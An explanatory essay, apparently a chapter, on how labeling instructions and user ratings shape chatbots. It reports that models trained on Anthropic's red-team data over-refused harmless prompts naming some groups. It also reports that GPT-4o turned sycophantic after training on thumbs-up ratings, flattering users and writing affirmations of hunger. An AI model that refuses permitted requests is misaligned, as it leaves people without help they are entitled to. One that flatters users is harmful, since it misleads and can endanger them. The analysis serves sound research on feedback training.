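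The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts from XSTest. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The differences broadly followed the training data, where "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness conversations and "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team ones. After training on the filtered data, the models refused less often for almost every term.

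This suggests that the models had learned to associate the names of some groups with harmful requests. But the filter removed about 6,700 comparisons, which could be as much as 16% of the harmlessness data, and the models trained on the filtered data also refused fewer unsafe prompts. A control that removed the same number of red-team comparisons at random would have shown how much of the change came from the identity terms.

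The test prompts were also unusual, because they came from a part of XSTest that asks about nonsensical discrimination against real groups. An invented example is "Why can't young people be trusted with umbrellas?" A model that refuses this question about one group might still answer an ordinary question about that group's history. But the oddness of the prompts doesn't explain why a model would refuse the question about African Americans four times as often as about older people.

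### Undefined terms or the collection rule

A precise definition of harm probably wouldn't have prevented the evasive answers. "I don't understand the question" is harmless under any sensible definition, so it would still have ranked above a response that recommended a spying app. Labelers had no criterion for marking evasiveness down and too few good responses to choose instead. Anthropic supplied the missing criterion for the evaluation in *Constitutional AI*. The shortage of good responses came from the collection rule and the early model that wrote most of the responses.

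BeaverTails, a later dataset built from Anthropic's red-team data, provides a rough test of how much definitions help. Its labelers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Even so, 45% of the preferred answers were harmful, about the same share as in Anthropic's data. Good definitions let labelers recognise when both answers are bad, but ranking the pair still means preferring the less bad one.

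Labelers preferred evasive answers less often in BeaverTails than in Anthropic's data. Chehbouni and colleagues found that about 19% of BeaverTails' harmless conversations were unhelpful. That fits the idea that how the data was collected matters more here than how the criteria were defined, since BeaverTails labelers judged single answers and didn't steer conversations towards harm. But the figure comes from an automatic classifier that made many mistakes, and the BeaverTails answers may have come from a better model.

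Leaving harm undefined is also the most likely reason that prompts about dinosaur noises ended up among the attacks, and such prompts could have contributed directly to over-refusal. If labelers prefer a confused response to a slightly rude one in a conversation about dinosaurs, the reward model learns to favour confusion in reply to a harmless question. Chehbouni and colleagues don't say how many of the prompts were irrelevant, so the size of this effect is unknown.

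The uneven refusals across groups have more to do with which prompts Anthropic collected. Even if harm had been defined, red-teamers would have kept writing prompts that named minorities, because any reasonable definition would include racism. The dataset needed more ordinary requests that named the same groups, such as a question about Hispanic authors or a recipe for a Jewish holiday, but no rule required them. OpenAI's blanket refusals had a similar cause, since its labelers had no quota for refusals of safe prompts.

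Bai and colleagues planned to collect new harmlessness data in which labelers would pick the best response, and they advised other developers to do the same. Yet many later researchers treated the conflict in the data as a fact about safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the project, and half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or a drawback of alignment. Some conflict is unavoidable, because a model can't both explain how to poison someone and refuse to, but a question about ending a contract creates no such conflict.

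## GPT-4o: user ratings collected without instructions

Anthropic mostly let its labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it did give them a task and some guidance. In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers from ordinary users, who were given neither. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

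### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

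OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's behaviour rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user) and included fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't explain what made up the primary signal or give any signal's weight.

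OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention an interaction between changes.

### What a thumbs-up leaves undefined

Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to open a cheese shop. He shows ChatGPT his resignation letter and asks what it thinks. ChatGPT calls the letter brave, corrects a spelling mistake and wishes him luck, and he clicks thumbs-up.

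A user who clicks thumbs-up on advice about opening a shop may have enjoyed being called brave, liked an answer that supported a decision he had already made, or appreciated the corrected spelling. He may also mean that the advice was good for him, but he can't know that until the shop has been open for a year or two. The click is the same in every case, so a reward based on it can't distinguish between pleasure, agreement, accuracy and long-term benefit.

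InstructGPT's labelers were given written definitions of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and they ranked several answers to each prompt. A ChatGPT user usually sees one answer, so a user who plans to quit his job and become a cheesemonger doesn't know that a franker answer might have asked about his savings. He also has more reason than a labeler to enjoy hearing that his resignation letter is brave, because he is the one being flattered.

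OpenAI can train labelers, compare their judgments and correct misunderstandings. Users haven't agreed to follow any standard, so none of their ratings is a labeling error, even if it serves OpenAI badly.

A thumbs-down is somewhat clearer since, as OpenAI points out, it usually means that something went wrong. But the user may be objecting to a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

### A written rule against flattery

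OpenAI had already written down that it didn't want this behaviour. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under the version dated 11 April, two weeks before the update, the model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. When users ask for a critique of their work, it should act as a firm sounding board, "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". It should not tell white lies, even to make someone feel better. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had covered this aim in February, when OpenAI published an earlier version of the rules.

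One of the worked examples shows how little of this a click can convey. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The acceptable answer praises its specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. The unacceptable answer is also warm and praises the details, but doesn't mention the syllable pattern. Both would probably please the poet. A rater would have to know the rule and notice the omission to mark the second one down.

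In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it teaches models to apply the principles in the Model Spec by using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But OpenAI doesn't ask users to read the Model Spec before they rate responses, and few probably have. If users preferred praise to criticism, training on their ratings taught the model to break the rule.

The primary reward signal may well have reflected the rule, because OpenAI says it considers adherence to the Model Spec, among other things, when choosing rewards. But the new signal came from users who had never been given the rule.

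### User votes compared with labelers' choices

OpenAI hasn't published its thumbs data, so outsiders can't check how strongly users favoured flattery. The votes on Chatbot Arena are the closest public counterpart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also broke down the lead of more agreeable answers over less agreeable ones by how much was at stake for the user, both for these votes and for their two other datasets.

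| Dataset | Who judged | Lead for agreeable answers, low stakes | Lead for agreeable answers, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | 7.8 points | 16.3 points |
| HH-RLHF | Labelers asked for the more helpful answer | 12.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

When the stakes were high, users' preference for agreement doubled, while the preference among Anthropic's labelers nearly disappeared. We would expect this if guidance makes people more careful about consequences. But the projects also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from the table that guidance was responsible.

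Users also preferred agreeable answers more strongly when they had signalled that they weren't open to disagreement. A developer who trains a model on these votes would teach it to give in to the people least willing to hear a correction.

Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that people do not simply prefer flattery. In Chatbot Arena, agreeable answers also led by 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim.

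### Flattery in controlled pairs

Real votes reflect flattery along with everything else that makes an answer good or bad. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effects of flattery and four other features: length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness.

To make a pair, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers, the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting. For sycophancy, they used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. The flattering version validated the user's view and mirrored the user's language.

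They measured skew, the percentage of pairs in which a model chooses the version with more of the feature. They also measured miscalibration, the percentage of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the majority of three human raters. They tested three commercial chatbots acting as judges and four open reward models trained on the same data.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They chose the list-style answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did.

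The training data had some of the same biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer was in list format, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small biases like these. On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

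Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the chatbot judges 75–85% of the time. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, because they often chose the more agreeable answer in different pairs than people did.

The human majority is a shaky standard here. The published instructions asked raters to pay close attention, choose the answer they preferred and justify the choice, but named no criteria. In that respect they resembled ChatGPT's users. The study scores agreement among the three raters as 1 if they were unanimous and 2/3 if they split two to one. Three people flipping coins would average

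¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%

and the raters averaged 74.1% on sycophancy. (The benchmark is approximate, because raters could also choose a tie.) They may each have had a consistent view of flattery and simply held different ones. Either way, a reward model that matched the majority perfectly would be matching something close to a coin flip.

### Adding counterexamples

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. OpenAI had similarly added low-rated refusals to its safety data. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original winning answer to the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature.

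Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the benefit was very uneven. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

For sycophancy, both changes are well within the margin of error. The repair may have been weak partly because, in each new pair, flattery was added to the answer that had already been ranked lower, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about flattery. Pairing a good answer with a flattering version of the same answer would have targeted flattery more directly.

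The small rise in miscalibration may also be an improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe it as overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattery less often than people did. But a developer with a rule against sycophancy wants a reward model to choose flattery less often than uninstructed raters do.

### Testing, weighting or instructions

OpenAI's own explanation of the GPT-4o update is mainly about weighting and testing, and there is a good case for both.

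An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user ratings score it 0.6 points above. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.4 points. Halving the weight of the primary signal puts it ahead by 0.1, so training starts to favour it even though the user ratings haven't changed.

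Still, if users in this example had been indifferent to flattery, reducing the weight of the primary signal would never have put the flattering answer ahead. The bias toward flattery comes from the ratings, and the weights only determine whether it changes which answer scores higher. OpenAI could have fixed the problem by lowering the weight of user ratings, collecting ratings with a clearer meaning, or adding a reward that directly penalised sycophancy.

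Shapira and colleagues propose a version of the last remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is the smallest that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the simplest case, where every agreeing answer gets the same bonus, the penalty cancels that bonus. The method needs a way to recognise agreement with a false claim, so somebody still has to supply a criterion for it, which users' clicks don't provide.

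The case for blaming testing is that OpenAI had several chances to stop the release. Its standard evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

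Some expert testers were concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against an A/B test in which a small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. It went with the test result and later said this was the wrong call.

Better tests would have kept the model from the public, but they wouldn't explain why training had produced it. The A/B test also relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward, since its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users clicked thumbs-up for flattery during training, they could be expected to do so again in the test, so the missing criterion affected both the training and one of the main checks on it. OpenAI had a similar problem with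 its 2019 summaries, when labelers who preferred copied sentences also judged the finished model.

The evidence that user ratings caused the sycophancy is weaker than the evidence in OpenAI's refusal case, where researchers fixed the data and retrained the model. The GPT-4o rollback removed every change in the update at once, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward.

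Feedback can't be the source of all sycophancy, either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretrained models to finished chatbots. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the sentence moved the model towards the suggested option.

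Every pretrained model already deferred to such claims, and a professor's opinion influenced it more than an unreliable person's. But when the researchers replied to a model's answer by saying they didn't think it was right, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training changed its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. That further training included fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so human feedback may not be the only cause even of this increase.

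This helps to explain why OpenAI needed a signal that limited GPT-4o's sycophancy, since a model may start out inclined to agree. It doesn't explain the sudden change in April. The previous version was noticeably less sycophantic, so something the update changed must have caused the increase.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That describes the aim better, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click, and OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure it. It also promised to let more users test models before release and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

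OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to announce small updates and their known limitations. It hadn't publicised the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

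These measures mostly concern testing and the use of ratings, and none gives users a definition of a good answer. A developer can instruct its contractors more easily than its users, and some contractors' manuals now include instructions to rate sycophantic answers lower.

User feedback can also have a clear meaning if the developer asks for something narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company evaluated the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. A flag can be mistaken, but it refers to accuracy, not to how much the user enjoyed the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

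OpenAI now teaches its models the Model Spec more directly, by having them work through many varied examples of how the principles apply. It also tests for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this too. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but is distinct from it, because a user can come to depend on a chatbot that often disagrees with him.

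### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on one set of test conversations. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a leaderboard entry from December 2025, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison, which covered 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when the model should correct or qualify what the user had said. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. It averaged 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it.

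The same experiment is relevant to one of OpenAI's suspicions about the April update, that memory made sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this happen in some cases but had no evidence that it happened broadly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

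The users and profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to tempt the models into flattery, so these figures don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. The rates also depend on an AI grader, although it matched human judgments on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from later in 2026.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which are presumably too discouraging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure wouldn't detect that fault, because it tracks how often a model agrees inappropriately, not how often it wrongly challenges a correct claim.

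## Contractor manuals: how labeling instructions are written today

OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on ratings from ChatGPT users, who had no instructions. By September 2026, it was also paying hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers to real users, and it told them to look out for sycophancy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published that month by the news site 404 Media, made the work public and described leaked guides, internal messages and real prompts. Project Lily was OpenAI's internal name for the work.

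Leaks and workers' accounts are the main evidence on current labeling manuals. They show what contractors had to do, but seldom how the trained model behaved afterward.

### The three stages of Project Lily

A labeler picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. A summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, such as what they have used it for and roughly where they live, may appear above the prompt. The labeler then writes a short summary of what the user seems to want.

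In the last stage, labelers critique and rate four responses to each prompt, according to *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026). They mark at least three passages in each response, explain why each passage works or doesn't, and then score the response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

OpenAI used the same format of four responses and a seven-point scale for the safety data behind its blanket refusals. The explanations record the labeler's reasons, which an ordinary comparison leaves out, but they would help only if OpenAI read them or used them in training.

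Under one of the guides, an excellent response understands the user's intent, provides "helpful and accurate assistance" and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists some faults that labelers check for: sycophancy, condescension, too many emojis and "AI-speak".

ChatGPT also mustn't present itself as human. It may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

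Labelers must escalate any task "with potential safety concerns" or with personal information. OpenAI told 404 Media that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation, but the company acknowledges that the model can miss some. Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's reviews of users who may be planning to hurt someone.

Cox says the contractors are training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK describes the project as model evaluation. The format suits both purposes, because the scores can provide comparisons for a reward model or show whether a new version of ChatGPT is better than the last one.

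### What the labeler has to decide

Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding to go fishing. He asks ChatGPT to help him write to her and adds that she is overreacting. One response says that she has good reason to be hurt and includes a draft apology. Another says that he is right and includes a draft note asking her to calm down.

The labeler's summary of the user's intent could decide which response is rated higher. The apology serves the user better if the labeler writes that he wants to make peace, and the second response does if the labeler writes that he wants support in a quarrel. The rule against sycophancy favours the apology either way, but the guide's definition of an excellent response doesn't rank understanding the user above or below being honest with him, so two labelers could follow the guide carefully and still disagree.

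Labelers would also have to decide how much warmth to allow. "I know what that's like" is forbidden, but "That sounds painful" seems safe because it makes no claim about ChatGPT's life. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is harder to classify, since it could be ordinary politeness or a claim to have feelings. A labeler who enjoys warmth could reward it to the point of flattery.

404 Media published only a few sentences from the guides, so the rest may settle some of these questions. Tech Times UK reports that labelers judge the faults by specific criteria. Leaving warmth to labelers' judgment may also be deliberate, as it was when Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" open.

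Despite these uncertainties, the labelers have a written reason to mark flattery down, unlike users who click thumbs-up. But no published comparison shows whether Project Lily has made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

The guide's definition includes accuracy, but labelers flag only obvious mistakes. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check facts more thoroughly. If so, a convincing but false answer could score 7 in this project and still lose overall, as long as OpenAI gives the accuracy checks enough weight.

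Google required similarly little fact-checking in 2023 from contractors who rated its chatbot Bard. Its guidelines, as reported by Fortune (2023), let them check for misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", without a rigorous fact check. In one worked example, Bard dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called "verifiably incorrect" but minor in an answer about who Michael Jackson was.

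That is a reasonable judgment about a film, but the same training documents also asked contractors to assess Bard's recommended doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A quick search may not catch a dangerous mistake in a dose, and labelers who miss it may reward the wrong answer because it reads better.

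Project Lily's procedures could also affect which prompts end up in the data. Labelers choose their own tasks, so they might avoid long or tedious conversations, and escalation could remove sensitive ones. If nobody rated the escalated prompts elsewhere, ChatGPT would get little feedback on how to be tactful about, say, a frightening diagnosis. OpenAI could prevent these gaps with quotas or by sending escalated prompts to specialists, and may already do so.

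### Meta's rules permitted harmful answers

A manual can also cover a subject explicitly and get it wrong. In August 2025, Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described a leaked Meta document that permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

*GenAI: Content Risk Standards* runs to more than 200 pages. According to a passage of the Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025), it defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable "when building and training" Meta's AI products. It is therefore a general policy for training, broader than a manual for comparing answers.

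Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. US Senator Markey noted in a letter criticising the company that it had called their inclusion an error.

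Meta could have checked every label against the document and found nothing wrong. Somebody had to object to the rule itself.

The standards also defined which answers were acceptable without defining which were good. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, acceptable outputs weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A limit like this helps with deciding whether to block an answer, but not with choosing between two acceptable ones. If one answer played along with a child's romantic message and another changed the subject, both were within the rules, and a labeler with only this document would have had no written reason to prefer the second.

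The document shows what Meta permitted, but not whether the rules changed a chatbot's behaviour. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) demanded material that might have helped answer that question: every draft and final version of the standards, Meta's evaluator guidelines, and its list of known gaps and exceptions.

### Manuals from labeling companies

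Developers often buy labels from intermediaries, some of which have accidentally made their manuals public. Futurism reports on safety guidelines from one of these companies, Surge AI, whose subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover subjects including medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content.

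Blum (2025) quotes a rule for labelers on claims that AI will take over the world: "Mark it as Unrelated to Safety." Le Bonniec, a critic in the article, thinks this reflects an excessive faith in technology. The rule isn't an instruction gap in the usual sense, because labelers know exactly what to do. The wording suggests that they were sorting text into categories, and such labels could train a safety filter as easily as a reward model.

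Scale AI, which supplied the labelers for OpenAI's 2019 summaries, left instructions for several clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises Business Insider's review of 85 of these documents. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google. They described weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them.

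These manuals therefore addressed faults that Google had already found. This approach fills known gaps efficiently, but it can't help with faults that nobody has noticed. It also makes the manuals sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them where the model is weak.

Other files described at least ten projects for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot should sound, along with labeled audio clips for training its speech. If the chatbot was trained to imitate the clips, a gap in those standards would have affected it directly rather than through a reward model.

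### Writing and revising the instructions

None of these leaks shows how the writers arrived at their rules. Discussing disagreements before drafting, as OpenAI's researchers did for their 2020 work on summaries, is a good start because a manual is most useful where sensible people differ. Writers who begin with a list of virtues are more likely to produce phrases such as "appropriately warm", which everyone accepts at first but has trouble applying.

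Worked examples can make such a phrase more precise, especially if they are close to the boundary. An example showing whether a chatbot may say "I'm so sorry to hear that" would settle more real cases than one showing that it shouldn't claim to be a chef, which hardly any labeler needs to be told. Labelers can also learn something from examples that the writers didn't intend. If every sycophantic example in a guide happened to contain an emoji, labelers might start to look for emojis and miss flattery without them.

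Before new labelers produce data, a company can test whether they apply the rules as intended. The answer key should come from the people who set the standard, as it did for OpenAI's recruits in 2020, because even trusted labelers may share a bad habit. Labelers also need new tests as the manual changes, since passing an old test is weak evidence that they can apply rules added later.

Questions from labelers can reveal gaps in the instructions before they show up in the data. Contractors on OpenAI's projects discuss difficult cases in Slack, a workplace chat service. An answer there may solve the immediate problem, but labelers who missed the conversation won't know about it unless someone adds it to the guide as a rule.

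One person who works on Project Lily said that the instructions constantly change and often conflict. Frequent changes may mean that OpenAI is finding and filling gaps, as it tried to do with weekly audits of its refusal data. Conflicts are worse, because labelers who remember different rules will disagree even if they are all careful. But one person's account doesn't establish how often conflicts arise or whether OpenAI resolves them quickly.

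### What happens to old labels

When a developer adds a rule to its labeling guide, it also still has the labels made under the old version. For example, suppose a guide encourages friendly answers, and labelers comparing two answers that differ only in their emojis choose the one with emojis in 70 of 100 comparisons. After the developer adds a rule against unnecessary emojis, they choose it in only 20 of 100.

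If a developer pools the two sets, and a share s of the comparisons is old, the answer with emojis wins at the rate

0.7s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.5s

It stays ahead as long as old labels make up more than 60% of the total. At 75%, it wins 57.5 comparisons in 100. By the formula from the flattery example, with β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of emojis by about 21. The developer would have a clear rule against emojis, labelers who followed it and a model that used more of them. (This assumes that the two sets cover similar prompts, so that the reward model can't tell which rule applies.)

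OpenAI's researchers ran into a version of this problem when they trained a model on outdated safety labels and it refused too much. Old labels become misleading when a new rule changes which response should win. If labelers only become stricter and take a point off all four responses to a prompt, the differences between the scores stay the same, so the comparisons don't change.

When a manual changes, the developer can discard the old labels, pay for new ones or correct the affected comparisons. Correcting for a new rule on emojis is fairly easy because a simple program can find them. A revised definition of warmth is much harder to apply, since someone has to reread the answers. If the developer records which version of the manual applied to each label, it can limit the search to labels made under the old version.

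### Training, time and pay

Researchers from the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among the respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time among workers' problems.

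These figures come from a small survey by organisations that campaign for the workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covered other kinds of data work, such as rating Google's search results. It can't show how often poor training distorted a chatbot's reward model, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume labelers understand a manual just because they received it.

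Time limits can undermine clear instructions. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli reproduces an account from a worker who rated AI responses for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. Within six months, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

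Another GlobalLogic worker described tasks with two responses. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,000 words take a little over four minutes, so the shorter limit would cut the time left for checking and rating from about 26 minutes to 11. Labelers under such pressure have good reason to judge by what they can see quickly, such as length, confidence or a neat list. OpenAI suspected that its labelers took a similar shortcut in 2019, when they rewarded copied sentences.

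The first worker came to doubt the quality of her own ratings. A contractor at another company, Appen, had warned the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The workers' claims are predictions, not measurements of the model, but they cover a part of the process that developers rarely describe.

Pay varies widely. The median wage in the union's survey was $15 an hour, whereas Project Lily reportedly paid more than $50 for work that one labeler called "very rote". Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reports chaotic scheduling and dismissals for unclear reasons on some better-paid projects. When a company doesn't explain a dismissal, the remaining labelers can't learn from it which rule to follow more carefully.

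### Labelers who used AI or ignored the rules

A week after revealing Project Lily, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do some of the work. According to an internal document, these projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the fastest way to get fired.

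Some contractors check the work of others. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also can't use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. To detect AI use, they look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast, and they aren't supposed to treat any single clue as decisive. If they suspect somebody, they mustn't explain why, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

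Secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it also makes a mistaken accusation hard to answer. Someone who works fast and often uses dashes could be wrongly suspected of using AI. One contractor did admit to using it, and showed 404 Media an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor said the job had brought no joy and explained, "I just needed a little boost."

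Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It told 404 Media that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

Secret AI use could matter more than ordinary carelessness because it might give many labelers the same bias. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, chatbot judges chose flattery far more often than people did. Suppose labelers who follow an anti-sycophancy rule choose the flattering answer in 40 of 100 pairs. If chatbots secretly supplied a tenth of the labels and chose the flattering answer in 80 of 100 pairs, the overall figure would rise to 44. With β = 0.1, training would then cut the odds of flattery about 11-fold instead of 58-fold.

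This calculation doesn't estimate what happened at OpenAI, because a chatbot that also received the guide might judge flattery more strictly. But it shows why a company would want to know whether a person or a chatbot produced its labels.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of labelers.

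The doubt is reasonable. If the better answer normally wins 80 of 100 comparisons, it still wins 77 when one labeler in 20 reverses every choice. The damage could be greater when only a few people label an unusual subject, or when a few people do most of a project's labeling, as in Anthropic's early data collection.

### What developers disclose

404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said it reviews chats only from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

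Contractors on Meta projects have also seen personal information. Four of them said that unredacted details were more common there than in similar work for other companies (Smith, 2025). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about the privacy of their conversations.

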